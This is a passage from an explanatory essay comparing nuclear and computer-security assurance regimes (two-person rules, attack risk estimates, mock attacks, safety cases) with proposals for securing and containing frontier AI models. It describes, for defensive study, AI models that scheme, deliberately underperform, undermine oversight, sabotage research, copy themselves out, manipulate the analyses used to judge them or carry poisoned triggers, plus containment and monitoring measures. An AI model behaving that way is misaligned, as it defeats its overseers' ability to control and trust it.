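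The rule makes an attack harder and riskier for a malicious insider, who cannot work alone with a weapon and has to deceive, overpower, recruit or coerce a partner whose duty is to watch. Trying to recruit a colleague is risky because the colleague may refuse and report the attempt. The cheating at Malmstrom suggests that people report one another less readily than the rule assumes, although sharing test answers is much less serious than helping to steal a warhead.

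Nobody can count the insiders the rule has deterred, so the case for it as a deterrent rests mainly on reasoning. Bunn hoped that mock attacks on nuclear sites could at least provide data on guards, and he wanted people independent of the guard force to design the exercises. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that the security contractor at Y-12 had cheated on such exercises for years. Its managers had told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target and how many attackers to expect. The force had received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses.

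On a panel recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed. That realisation led to their later collection of cases.

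## Can the risk of a deliberate attack be given a number?

US weapon designers must keep the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident below one in a million, but the published rules give no such figure for deliberate misuse. Some analysts think attacks should have figures too. They usually propose probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for reactor accidents and which the US Department of Homeland Security took up for terrorism after 2001. In its simplest form it multiplies three estimates:

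risk = probability of an attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequence of success

Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of being attacked each year, an attack has a 20% chance of success, and a successful attack would kill 5,000 people. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 5,000, or ten expected deaths a year, which the owner can compare with the cost of better guards.

### Why the likelihood of an attack is the hardest term

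Engineers can estimate the consequences of an attack from physical facts, such as how much radioactive material a building holds and how many people live downwind. They can learn something about an attack's chance of success by staging mock attacks. The likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate because it depends on the intentions of people who hide them. There may be no past attacks to count, and the group that eventually attacks may not exist when the building opens.

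The terms also affect one another. Attackers prefer weak and valuable targets, so a better fence can make an attack both less likely to happen and less likely to succeed, and may send the attackers somewhere else. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that the chance of success depends on the attacker's patience, because someone who waits until success is nearly certain will attack rarely and usually succeed.

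Multiplying the three terms does not reduce these uncertainties. If the annual chance of an attack could be anywhere between one in 100 and one in 100,000, the risk is uncertain by a factor of at least 1,000, however carefully the analyst estimates the other two terms.

### The 2011 study of nuclear weapons sites

After September 2001, the cost of guarding US nuclear weapons sites rose at a rate the government could not sustain. Congress told the agency responsible to ask the National Academies for advice, and the result was the National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011). The committee had to judge whether risk-based methods, including probabilistic ones, could improve on the agency's existing approach. It also considered how to account for deterrence and how to balance physical security against cyber security.

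The National Research Council committee advised against using probabilistic risk assessment "at this time" to design security for the sites. Its main reason was that no comprehensive analysis could define the strategies a creative adversary might use, or the probability of each. It did not think more precise figures would significantly improve planning. It also said that no risk method could determine how much the government should spend, because the amount of risk to accept is partly a political choice.

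The National Research Council still wanted the agency to borrow some of the method's tools. The first step in its "total systems approach" is to work out how guards, barriers, alarms and outside forces depend on one another, as an engineer would for a complicated machine. The Council also recommended that planners invent a wider range of attacks, consider what an adversary would want to achieve, and keep track of what an adversary could find out about each site. It advised officials speaking to Congress to concentrate on how they managed the risk rather than on its size.

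One member dissented, mainly to stress that a single body should have authority over the whole security system. The public version leaves out the committee's findings about the sites because they are too sensitive, so outsiders can follow the argument about probability but can't check it against what the committee saw.

### Attackers who respond to the analysis

Brown and Cox were answering an article by Ezell and colleagues, who saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and estimating that of a natural disaster or an engineering failure. In their view, all such estimates reflect what the analyst knows.

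Brown and Cox reply that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, avoids the bottom two as too difficult, and chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A different attacker, unsure of his own abilities, picks whichever attack the defender rates most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack then happens, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate because he would have followed that too.

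Keeping the analysis secret prevents this, but the attacker may still do his own research. In their main example, attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked and nobody had prepared. Spending the whole defence budget on one target cuts the deaths there to 100,000, while splitting it cuts them to 200,000 at either target. A defender who relies on a conventional analysis predicts attack B and spends all the money there. The table shows the expected deaths, calculated from their figures.

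| What the attacker can learn before choosing | All defences at B | Defences split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work (he prefers A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is best only if the attacker can't learn much. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn does better to split the budget, because that makes the worst result far less bad. Brown and Cox mistakenly say that, because the attacker sometimes gives up, the defender's risk is lowest in the last row. That row has fewer attacks, but by their figures a successful attack is more likely there than in the first row (72% against 60%).

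Attackers can also act on false beliefs. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, recalls that al-Qaeda considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target in 2001 but decided against it, partly because it wrongly believed the airspace was protected. A careful analyst would have left that protection out of a risk estimate because it did not exist.

Even plentiful breach data could mislead. Brown and Cox invent a record of some 2,000 attacks:

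| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A. But B is the easier attack for both groups, and it looks hard only because the elite attackers have seldom tried it. If better defences against A push those attackers towards B, the share of attacks that succeed will rise.

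Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had only "repackaged" limitations that he and his colleagues had already described. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that he had not dealt with any of their examples. They also rejected the suggestion that intelligence analysts could fix the problem by considering what terrorists know, writing that this could be worse than useless when the attacker knows things the analysts do not.

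The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Brown and Cox object to a single figure based only on what the defender knows, but they use many probabilities in their own examples. They recommend considering a range of probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad.

### The case for using numbers anyway

An agency that can afford a new fence or better screening, but not both, will find it hard to weigh words such as "serious" and "moderate" against a price. Even if it refuses to estimate the chance of an attack, its decision implies an estimate. Suppose a barrier costs $10 million a year and would cut the damage from an attack from $10 billion to $5 billion. The barrier pays for itself if the chance of such an attack is above one in 500 a year. An agency that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, and colleagues can challenge that estimate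 more easily if it is written down.

The figure need not be precise to be useful. If the fence is the better purchase whether the chance of an attack is one in 100 or one in 10,000, nobody has to settle which figure is right. Herley partly defends the use of probability, which is surprising given his work on untestable claims. People who avoid probabilities, which critics say analysts lack for many attacks, still make subjective judgements about which attacks are plausible. Real attackers are also more predictable than the perfect adversary of theory, because they have limited knowledge and find it hard to change their plans.

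Brown and Cox sharply criticise expert judgement, citing Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting as evidence that experts do slightly worse than random guessing when they predict what other nations, combatants and leaders will do. Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging. Some people forecast consistently better than others, and training, teamwork and averaging forecasts all helped. The organisers measured accuracy by scoring every forecast as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

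But forecasts can't be scored without outcomes, and those tournaments mostly asked about events that would happen or not within months. If one expert gives a plant a one-in-1,000 chance of attack each year and another says one in 10,000, both put the chance of 20 years without an attack at 98% or more. If no attack occurs in that time, their scores will be almost the same. A good record on ordinary political questions is some evidence that a forecaster can be trusted on rare attacks, but it is indirect.

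### A specified attacker and a mock attack

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear plants in the United States, avoids estimating how likely an attack is by assuming that one takes place. It sets a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their equipment and tactics. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes this as the most severe attack that the plant's guards must be able to repel. A 2007 revision allowed for attackers who split into teams and enter from several directions. A design basis threat resembles the threats in a Common Criteria security target, except that the regulator writes it and the plant's owner cannot choose an easier one.

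Inspectors then test the guards in force-on-force exercises. They tour the site, rehearse attacks on a model of it, and design scenarios to test its weak points, with help from serving special operations troops. A few weeks later, a mock attacking force tries to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use simulated weapons, while a separate shift of guards protects the plant.

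The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results for 2025, which include one fuel facility. Of 33 exercises, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. In the marginal exercise, the attackers destroyed part of a target set before the guards stopped them. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

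Earlier results were far worse. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticized the NRC, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. He puts the recent failure rate at 5 to 10% of plants a year. The improvement is probably real, since the NRC increased the number of assumed attackers after 2001.

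An exercise tests whether a plant's guards, using a particular plan, can stop attackers of a specified strength in one scenario. It can expose faults that a reviewer would not find on paper. According to the NRC, exercises have led plants to change how their guards move and identify targets, so that the guards are less likely to shoot each other. Inspectors still find deficiencies at plants that have been through several earlier exercises.

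The failure rate in the exercises, two in 33 or about 6%, is not the chance that a real attack would succeed. Even if all the exercises were alike, so few results would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 20%. Real attackers would also choose the plant and the day, and might be stronger than the design basis threat. Lyman notes that the NRC has never required plants to defend against attack from the air by jets or drones, so no exercise tests that.

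The exercises are artificial in other ways. Power Magazine reports that plants get advance notice, partly for safety. The operator also receives the attackers' detailed plan, because it has to prepare the simulations and the controllers' instructions, and it can challenge parts of the scenario as unrealistic. The attack can therefore surprise the guards only if the operator keeps the plan from them, which the contractor at Y-12 failed to do. The industry's lobbying group manages one of the two mock attacking forces and two power companies manage the other, although the NRC and its military advisers supervise both forces.

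In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, a paper from the NRC's senior manager, King (2026) argues that simulations and time-outs can distort the results. He also thinks the labels "effective" and "ineffective" have encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and arguments over scenarios. He proposes dropping the labels, letting plants write more of the scenarios, limiting how complex the scenarios can be, and excluding certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. Some of this is reasonable, because a plant that fears a bad mark has a motive to hide its weaknesses. But without the labels, the NRC would no longer publish the yearly count of failures, one of the few public figures on how guards perform.

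In April 2026 the commissioners went further than King had asked. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that they decided to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, after which the plants will run the exercises and the NRC will observe one at each site. The NRC protects against conflicts of interest by using independent attackers, standard equipment and scenarios it writes itself, but its own background paper says it does not use these protections when it observes a plant's exercise. Lyman calls the change "legally dubious" because a 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations with such exercises at least every three years.

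### Why safeguards accumulate

Waiting can't settle the argument between Lyman and the NRC, because if no one attacks a plant in the next ten years, the NRC can say the old exercises were unnecessary and Lyman can say the plants were lucky.

This is an example of Herley's problem that a breach can prove a system insecure but nothing can prove it secure, so nobody can disprove a claim that a safeguard is necessary. To refute "every secure password has at least eight characters", a critic would have to produce a secure password with six, and no observation can show that it is secure. New attacks can therefore justify adding safeguards, but no observation can justify removing an old one.

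Herley uses password advice as an example of where this leads. Each rule may protect against some attack, but people have treated all of them as necessary. Someone who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, he says it took decades to discover that some of the advice was wrong.

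Comparing users of a safeguard with non-users often doesn't show whether it works. Passengers on a ship without lifeboats are no worse off than other passengers unless the ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a researcher would have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether the safeguard made a difference.

Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a safeguard should visibly help. If those conditions occur and the results are no better, the claim that the safeguard helps was wrong. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because a defender can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough. A design basis threat has the advantage of being much more definite.

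Schneier (2016) thought Herley mostly right but argued in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* that people can still compare how much protection different measures give for their cost, even if this is "more of an art than a science". Herley agreed in the comments, and added that such comparisons achieve little if people can insist that a measure is necessary despite evidence that it has had no effect. Another reader pointed out that a safeguard can become redundant, for example when a programming language makes a whole class of errors impossible and an older defence against them is no longer needed. This is a good answer where it applies, but it requires a proof that the new measure covers everything the old one did.

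Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, accepts that no guarantee is final and proposes to improve guarantees as flaws are found. When someone finds a flaw that a method missed, engineers should repair the method as well as the product. This should make methods better over time, but it doesn't help anyone decide which safeguards to drop, since each new flaw normally adds a requirement.

In practice, safeguards do get removed, usually for financial or political reasons. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) follows Herley in describing steady pressure to add controls and resistance to removing them. The rising costs at the weapons sites after 2001 fit that description, but the NRC's recent cuts show that a change of government can overcome the resistance. Neither the additions nor the cuts were based on tests of which measures worked.

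### What a regime can claim

The regimes in earlier sections make claims of different strengths, and people often mistake a weaker one for a stronger one.

| Claim | What supports it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This search found no flaw | A record of who searched, how and for how long | Evidence that they found one, or did not search as described |
| The system resists this class of attacker | Failed attempts by people at least that capable, and a design that explains the failures | One success by an attacker in the class |
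| The chance of a breach is a stated figure per year | Breach records from similar systems with similar attackers | A long record with many more or fewer breaches than predicted |

The claim that a particular search found no flaw is easy to defend but guarantees little. Cryptographers rely on this kind of claim when they trust a cipher that many clever people have failed to break, though Schneier concedes that someone cleverer might break it tomorrow.

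A Common Criteria laboratory claims more than that its search for attacks failed when it decides that a product resists attackers with High attack potential, and so does the NRC when it finds that a plant can defeat the design basis threat. Such a claim is useful because a single counterexample can overturn it, which makes it testable in Herley's sense. To justify it after a failed search, the examiners have to argue that they searched at least as well as such an attacker would. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) also notes that "all security claims have a lifetime", since each holds only for a given system and a given model of the attacker.

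A yearly probability of breach also requires an estimate of how often such attackers will come and how often stronger ones will. If there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker too strong for the defences will come, the yearly risk of breach is about 1% or more, however well the system does in tests against weaker attackers. Banks can estimate card fraud this way because they see a great deal of it, but the owner of a warhead has no such record.

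The probability of a breach is easier to estimate if we assume an attack is under way. With the four-hour average from the student break-ins in the *Conference Report*, the chance of a breach within t hours of effort is about 1 − e^(−t/4), or 22% in the first hour. To turn that into a risk per year, we would also need to know how often students like these attack the system, and for how long.

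## What have people proposed to borrow for containing AI?

Developers of the most capable AI models have no trustworthy failure rate for theft or escape, and they can't safely wait for one. Some of them, along with research institutes and security specialists, have started to borrow from older assurance regimes. They want to stop thieves from copying a model, limit what the model itself can do, and prove to outsiders that the protections work. A measure can serve one of these aims and do nothing for another. Keeping thieves out, for example, does not limit what the model can do. Nearly all the measures below are either voluntary commitments by companies or proposals.

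### RAND's five security levels

Thieves would want a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because these hold its abilities. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief could run such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words), without the developer's restrictions. The report defines five security levels by which attackers a system should be able to stop.

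| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some measures that first appear at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
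| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. They assigned a defence against a particular attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight attacks scored 1 for everyone up to criminal syndicates and insiders but higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could easily overlook them.

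RAND's levels are closer to the Common Criteria's grades of vulnerability analysis than to the EALs, because they are defined by the attacker to be resisted rather than by the depth of examination. A reader can therefore learn more about the intended protection from "SL4" than from "EAL4", but not whether anyone has checked that the protection is in place. RAND offered the levels as guidance for security teams and stated that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

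Many national security experts told the RAND researchers that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew about had never become public, so an estimate based on detected attacks would be systematically too low. RAND also distrusted estimates of what an attack costs, because a state that has already built its tools can reuse them at little cost. The same objection applies to an attack-potential score based on the months needed to find a weakness, if the attacker found it years ago.

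The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and would probably need help from national security agencies. The upper levels are therefore based on informed opinion. The number of layers is also meaningful only if they are independent, since eight layers that rely on the same faulty chip could all fail together.

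### Two-party control at Anthropic

In July 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it was introducing two-party control. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the system in place by May 2025. An employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Taking over one employee's account should therefore not be enough to reach the weights.

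This control requires less of the second person than the nuclear two-person rule does. The colleague approves a request, but Anthropic does not say that they watch what happens next or can recognise a wrong step. In that respect, the control is more like the second key in a missile launch centre.

Two-party control is one of more than 100 measures in Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard. Despite the shared number, ASL-3 covers fewer insiders than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders in general. ASL-3 covers only "basic" insiders, meaning employees who have no access to the systems that process weights. Anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, counts as a sophisticated insider and is excluded. According to Anthropic's policy log (2026), the company widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it activated the standard. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly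 sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic therefore does not claim that the standard will stop theft by the employees who use two-party control. The control should still make theft harder for them, since they need a colleague's approval. Anthropic listed better protection against sophisticated insiders among the improvements it still had to make.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, recommends stronger security than the company promises. Anthropic undertakes to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, although the specifics may change. For the whole industry, the policy recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once models reach certain thresholds. One is the ability to stand in for the scarce experts a team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to automate or dramatically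 speed up AI research. At the research threshold, the policy also recommends controls that even the chief executive could not get around, which would cover the insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the company had previously committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a company that held back alone might fall behind less careful competitors. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

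Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that by 2 April the company had started two "moonshot" research projects on stronger security, though starting research is far from having a defence. The policy describes these projects as a search for unconventional defences against the world's best-resourced attackers.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists formed in March 2025, has made the most detailed attempt to turn RAND's top level, SL5, into requirements. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Their first draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and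 chips.

Much of the draft adapts rules that governments already use for secret information.

| Proposed measure | Where it comes from | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Two authorised people always present in the protected rooms | Two-person integrity | One corrupt or careless employee |
| Approval by two people for critical operations on weights, enforced by technical means | The US standards agency's rule on dual authorisation | One stolen account |
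| Five tiers of vetting and monitoring for staff | Government security clearances | Recruiting a spy |
| Sealed rooms with shielding against stray radio signals | US intelligence agencies' rules for secure facilities | Eavesdropping from outside |
| Two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites | The National Security Agency's "Rule of Two" | A common-cause failure in one supplier's product |

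The dual-authorisation rule that Thiergart and colleagues adopt also includes a suggestion to rotate the pairs, so that two people have less chance to plan something together. They also require at least one of the two to come from the most heavily vetted tier. The draft combines screening and mutual supervision, the two parts of the nuclear approach to personnel. Its requirement for two people in the room is closer to the nuclear rule than Anthropic's approval system is.

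This is version 0.1, not a settled standard. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private companies, which lack a government's investigative powers, can vet people well enough. They also don't know whether long-distance links can be secured against states. They thank senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

Other proposals assume that companies will not reach SL5 without help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments have the authority and facilities that SL5 needs. It also argues that each extra layer of security costs a company more, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Digital's VAX security kernel, which too few customers wanted to buy, lends the economic argument some support. The suggested remedies include shared facilities, public money and guaranteed government purchases. In *A Sprint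 Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the RAND study, calls for a national programme in the United States to reach SL5.

### A secret too big to steal quickly

One of the measures is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. It owes little to locks or clearances, and it can slow a thief down because weights are so large. If a model occupies two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte per second, copying the whole model would take about 23 days. A rate limit gives less protection against a covert channel that leaks an encryption key, because a key is short enough to leak quickly.

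RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limits on outbound data. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version with its ASL-3 protections in 2025, and hoped eventually to set the limit low enough that the company would probably detect a thief before they finished copying the model's weights. A low limit is harder to set at a company that serves millions of customers, because it has to send them a lot of data.

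Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the limit in hardware, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the data that must legitimately leave. The limit also does not protect small secrets. In a follow-up to its work on weights, RAND proposed five further levels for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so they are much harder to contain than a large file.

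### Treating the model as an insider

The second aim is to protect other things from the model, rather than the model from thieves. People were writing about this long before any model posed a serious risk. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for confining a superintelligent AI, which he adapted from work on an old computer security problem, how to stop a program from leaking information. He hoped only that confinement might delay the harm.

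*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy, took a more practical approach. A sensible team would test a very capable AI before using it, but the AI could make the tests dangerous by interfering with them or influencing the people running them. The paper set out what a safe container for testing would need, which existing tools might help, and where those tools were weak. In 2017 the three published guidelines for building such software. Like the Air Force panel of 1972, they assumed that the program inside might be hostile. They had no such AI to test a container on, so the papers offer careful reasoning but no evidence that containment works.

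By 2026 the idea had appeared in practical security documents. Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned or compromised models as "a distinct form of insider threat", because a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Their draft does not yet contain measures specifically for this threat, and they expect the defences against states to address much of it. That is plausible for some defences, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data, which works the same way whoever is trying to send the data, but vetting employees gives a company no information about its model.

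One part of the proposed design does account for models that do research. Only tested and signed code may run in the enclaves that hold the weights. Experiments that a model writes and runs itself must stay in confined, low-privilege environments elsewhere on the network. Reviewing every experiment would slow research too much, so the draft allows unreviewed code but keeps it away from the weights, the most valuable asset. A separation kernel handles untrusted software in much the same way.

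Anthropic's policy also counts AI systems among the insiders. The company plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. For the industry, it recommends dividing up access, restricting what models can do and reviewing the code they write. A developer could at first rely mainly on a model's inability to do serious damage unnoticed. As models improve, this becomes less reliable, and the developer would need more monitoring and better evidence about how the model tends to behave.

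### How to build a safety case

A government or customer has no reason to trust a developer's claim that its limits work, even if the claim is true. The most popular proposal for convincing outsiders is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other industries followed. AI researchers' interest in it has grown quickly since 2024, when Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases part of its research programme.

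In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe three components of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts people can check, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. The person building the case starts with one broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

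The outgoing data limit makes a simple invented example. The main claim is that an intruder on the research network can't copy the weights before the security team cuts the connection, because copying takes 23 days and the team would notice within three. This depends on three smaller claims: that software cannot change the limit, that no other copy of the weights exists outside the enclave, and that the team would notice within three days. An inspection of the hardware could support the first, an inventory the second and a series of mock attacks the third. A critic can see which claims to challenge, and a forgotten backup on another server would refute the case even if the other claims held.

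Lee and colleagues explain why this is harder for an AI model than for a railway signal. Engineers design a signal to a specification, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There is often no correct answer to test against, so the argument becomes a comparison, such as "no more dangerous than the system already in use". The supplier of a model may also change it without telling the companies that build on it. Patches cause a similar problem for products with Common Criteria certificates.

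They propose a set of reusable templates and a safety case that developers keep updating as new test results arrive. They tried the approach on an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, which shows that the templates can be applied to a real system. But a tendering tool is much easier to assess than a model that might be working against its examiners.

### Tests for models in national security

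Pistillo and Stix (2025) wrote *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* for US defence and intelligence agencies that were about to revise their AI rules. Their employer, Apollo Research, tests models for scheming (pursuing misaligned aims while hiding them), so it has a professional interest in the tests they recommend.

They accept that no test can show that a model will behave as intended. They suggest something like a "background check", which looks for evidence that a model is unreliable. Agencies would test whether the model deceives people, deliberately underperforms or undermines oversight, and would also test the safeguards around it. A clean result would mean only that the examiners had found nothing, and the record of screening human insiders suggests some caution in relying on it.

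The timing and consequences of the tests may matter more than the list of tests. Pistillo and Stix want agencies to write down in advance what results they would accept, much as a security target lists a product's security claims before evaluation begins. Agencies would first use a model for unclassified, low-stakes tasks, then gradually for more sensitive ones, and would return it to testing if it behaved in worrying ways. Pistillo and Stix also suggest that large production contracts depend on the results. This would give the tests some force before any new rule took effect, since the Pentagon had already hired four AI companies to build prototypes in mid-2025. All of these are recommendations that agencies could ignore.

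### Have AI researchers borrowed the right parts?

Some safety engineers think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan make this argument in the most detail in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). AI researchers justify using safety cases partly by pointing to their success in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails unless AI researchers also adopt the techniques those industries use.

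Their main complaint is that many AI safety cases start with a finished model and rely on tests to show that it is safe to release. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its hazards throughout design and manufacture, not just because it passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start a safety case before training, use it to guide how they build the model, and maintain it until they retire the model. In the 1970s, Schell made much the same complaint about testing and patching computers.

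Feakins and colleagues also raise several objections to how safety cases for AI are constructed. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. One influential paper proposes a "risk case" to set against the safety case, although Britain's defence ministry had considered and rejected that method. They also find the phrase "national security safety case" odd, because engineers have traditionally kept safety and security cases separate. That separation is hard to maintain for a misaligned model, because the model itself may be the adversary.

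The criticism is fair, but AI researchers have some defence. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that one early framework was presented as adaptable to decisions about training. A stronger defence comes from Lee and colleagues, who wrote two months earlier that the classical method relies on engineers knowing what they are building, and that AI developers often don't. Careful decisions during training are worth less as evidence if nobody can predict what they will produce. But Lee and colleagues also want the safety case to follow a system through its life, so the two groups disagree less than the tone of the criticism suggests.

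Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks that asking developers to argue for safety harms their reasoning, and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long worried about the same thing, which they call "paper safety", meaning a document that exists to approve a decision someone has already made. In their view, a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That is good practice, but a company under commercial pressure could still do it badly.

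### Who would check the argument?

Lee and colleagues propose outside checks for AI, like those the Common Criteria provide for security products. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would check each safety case, and a registry shared between agencies would store the approved versions so that oversight bodies could trace changes.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it held several certificates, including ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 42001 for AI management. These show that auditors have examined how the company runs its processes, but not that its systems resist an attacker of a stated strength, which a Common Criteria evaluation tries to establish.

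The SL5 draft would require certified components, such as encryption devices validated under a US government standard. It also reproduces a US government rule that refers readers to ISO/IEC 15408, the ISO version of the Common Criteria, for guidance on security design. This reference is not a proposal to evaluate an AI model at an EAL. The ISO project on attack potential for image recognition is closer to such a proposal, but it concerns attacks on AI systems rather than by them.

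For now, developers mostly assess themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It had judged that the model was below the threshold at which its policy required an argument about this risk, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic has since started publishing regular risk reports, which also cover its security controls. It also grades its own progress towards its goals. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), it completed a goal for internal testing of its misuse safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early.

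Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an outside review of a risk report, and has required the trust to approve the reviewers. This partly solves the problem that Anderson saw in the Common Criteria, where the vendor picks its own examiner. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and Anthropic thinks the best long-term answer is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

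An independent reviewer would still have to rely on evidence from the developer, and AI systems increasingly help to produce that evidence. Anthropic's policy warns that capable models might manipulate the analyses people use to judge them. Thompson's corrupt compiler posed a similar problem, because reading the source code did not reveal the corruption.

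## Does the comparison with a misaligned AI model hold?

Anyone who borrows from the Common Criteria or nuclear surety to contain a misaligned model assumes that the model resembles the adversaries those regimes were designed for. The comparison holds well for protections that work the same way whatever the model intends, but poorly wherever someone has to judge the model by its behavior or explanations. People argued about this only in theory until 2026, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI got into real companies' computers during tests, which provided some evidence.

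### An adversary that can study its examiners

The designers of class A1 assumed that a malicious program might already be inside the computer. A reference monitor gives that program no more access than a harmless one, and it could treat a misaligned model the same way. The resemblance is closest if someone corrupted the model deliberately. Pistillo and Stix point out that an insider or a foreign state could design a model to be misaligned, or poison it so that a particular trigger causes the bad behaviour, much like the trap door in Multics.

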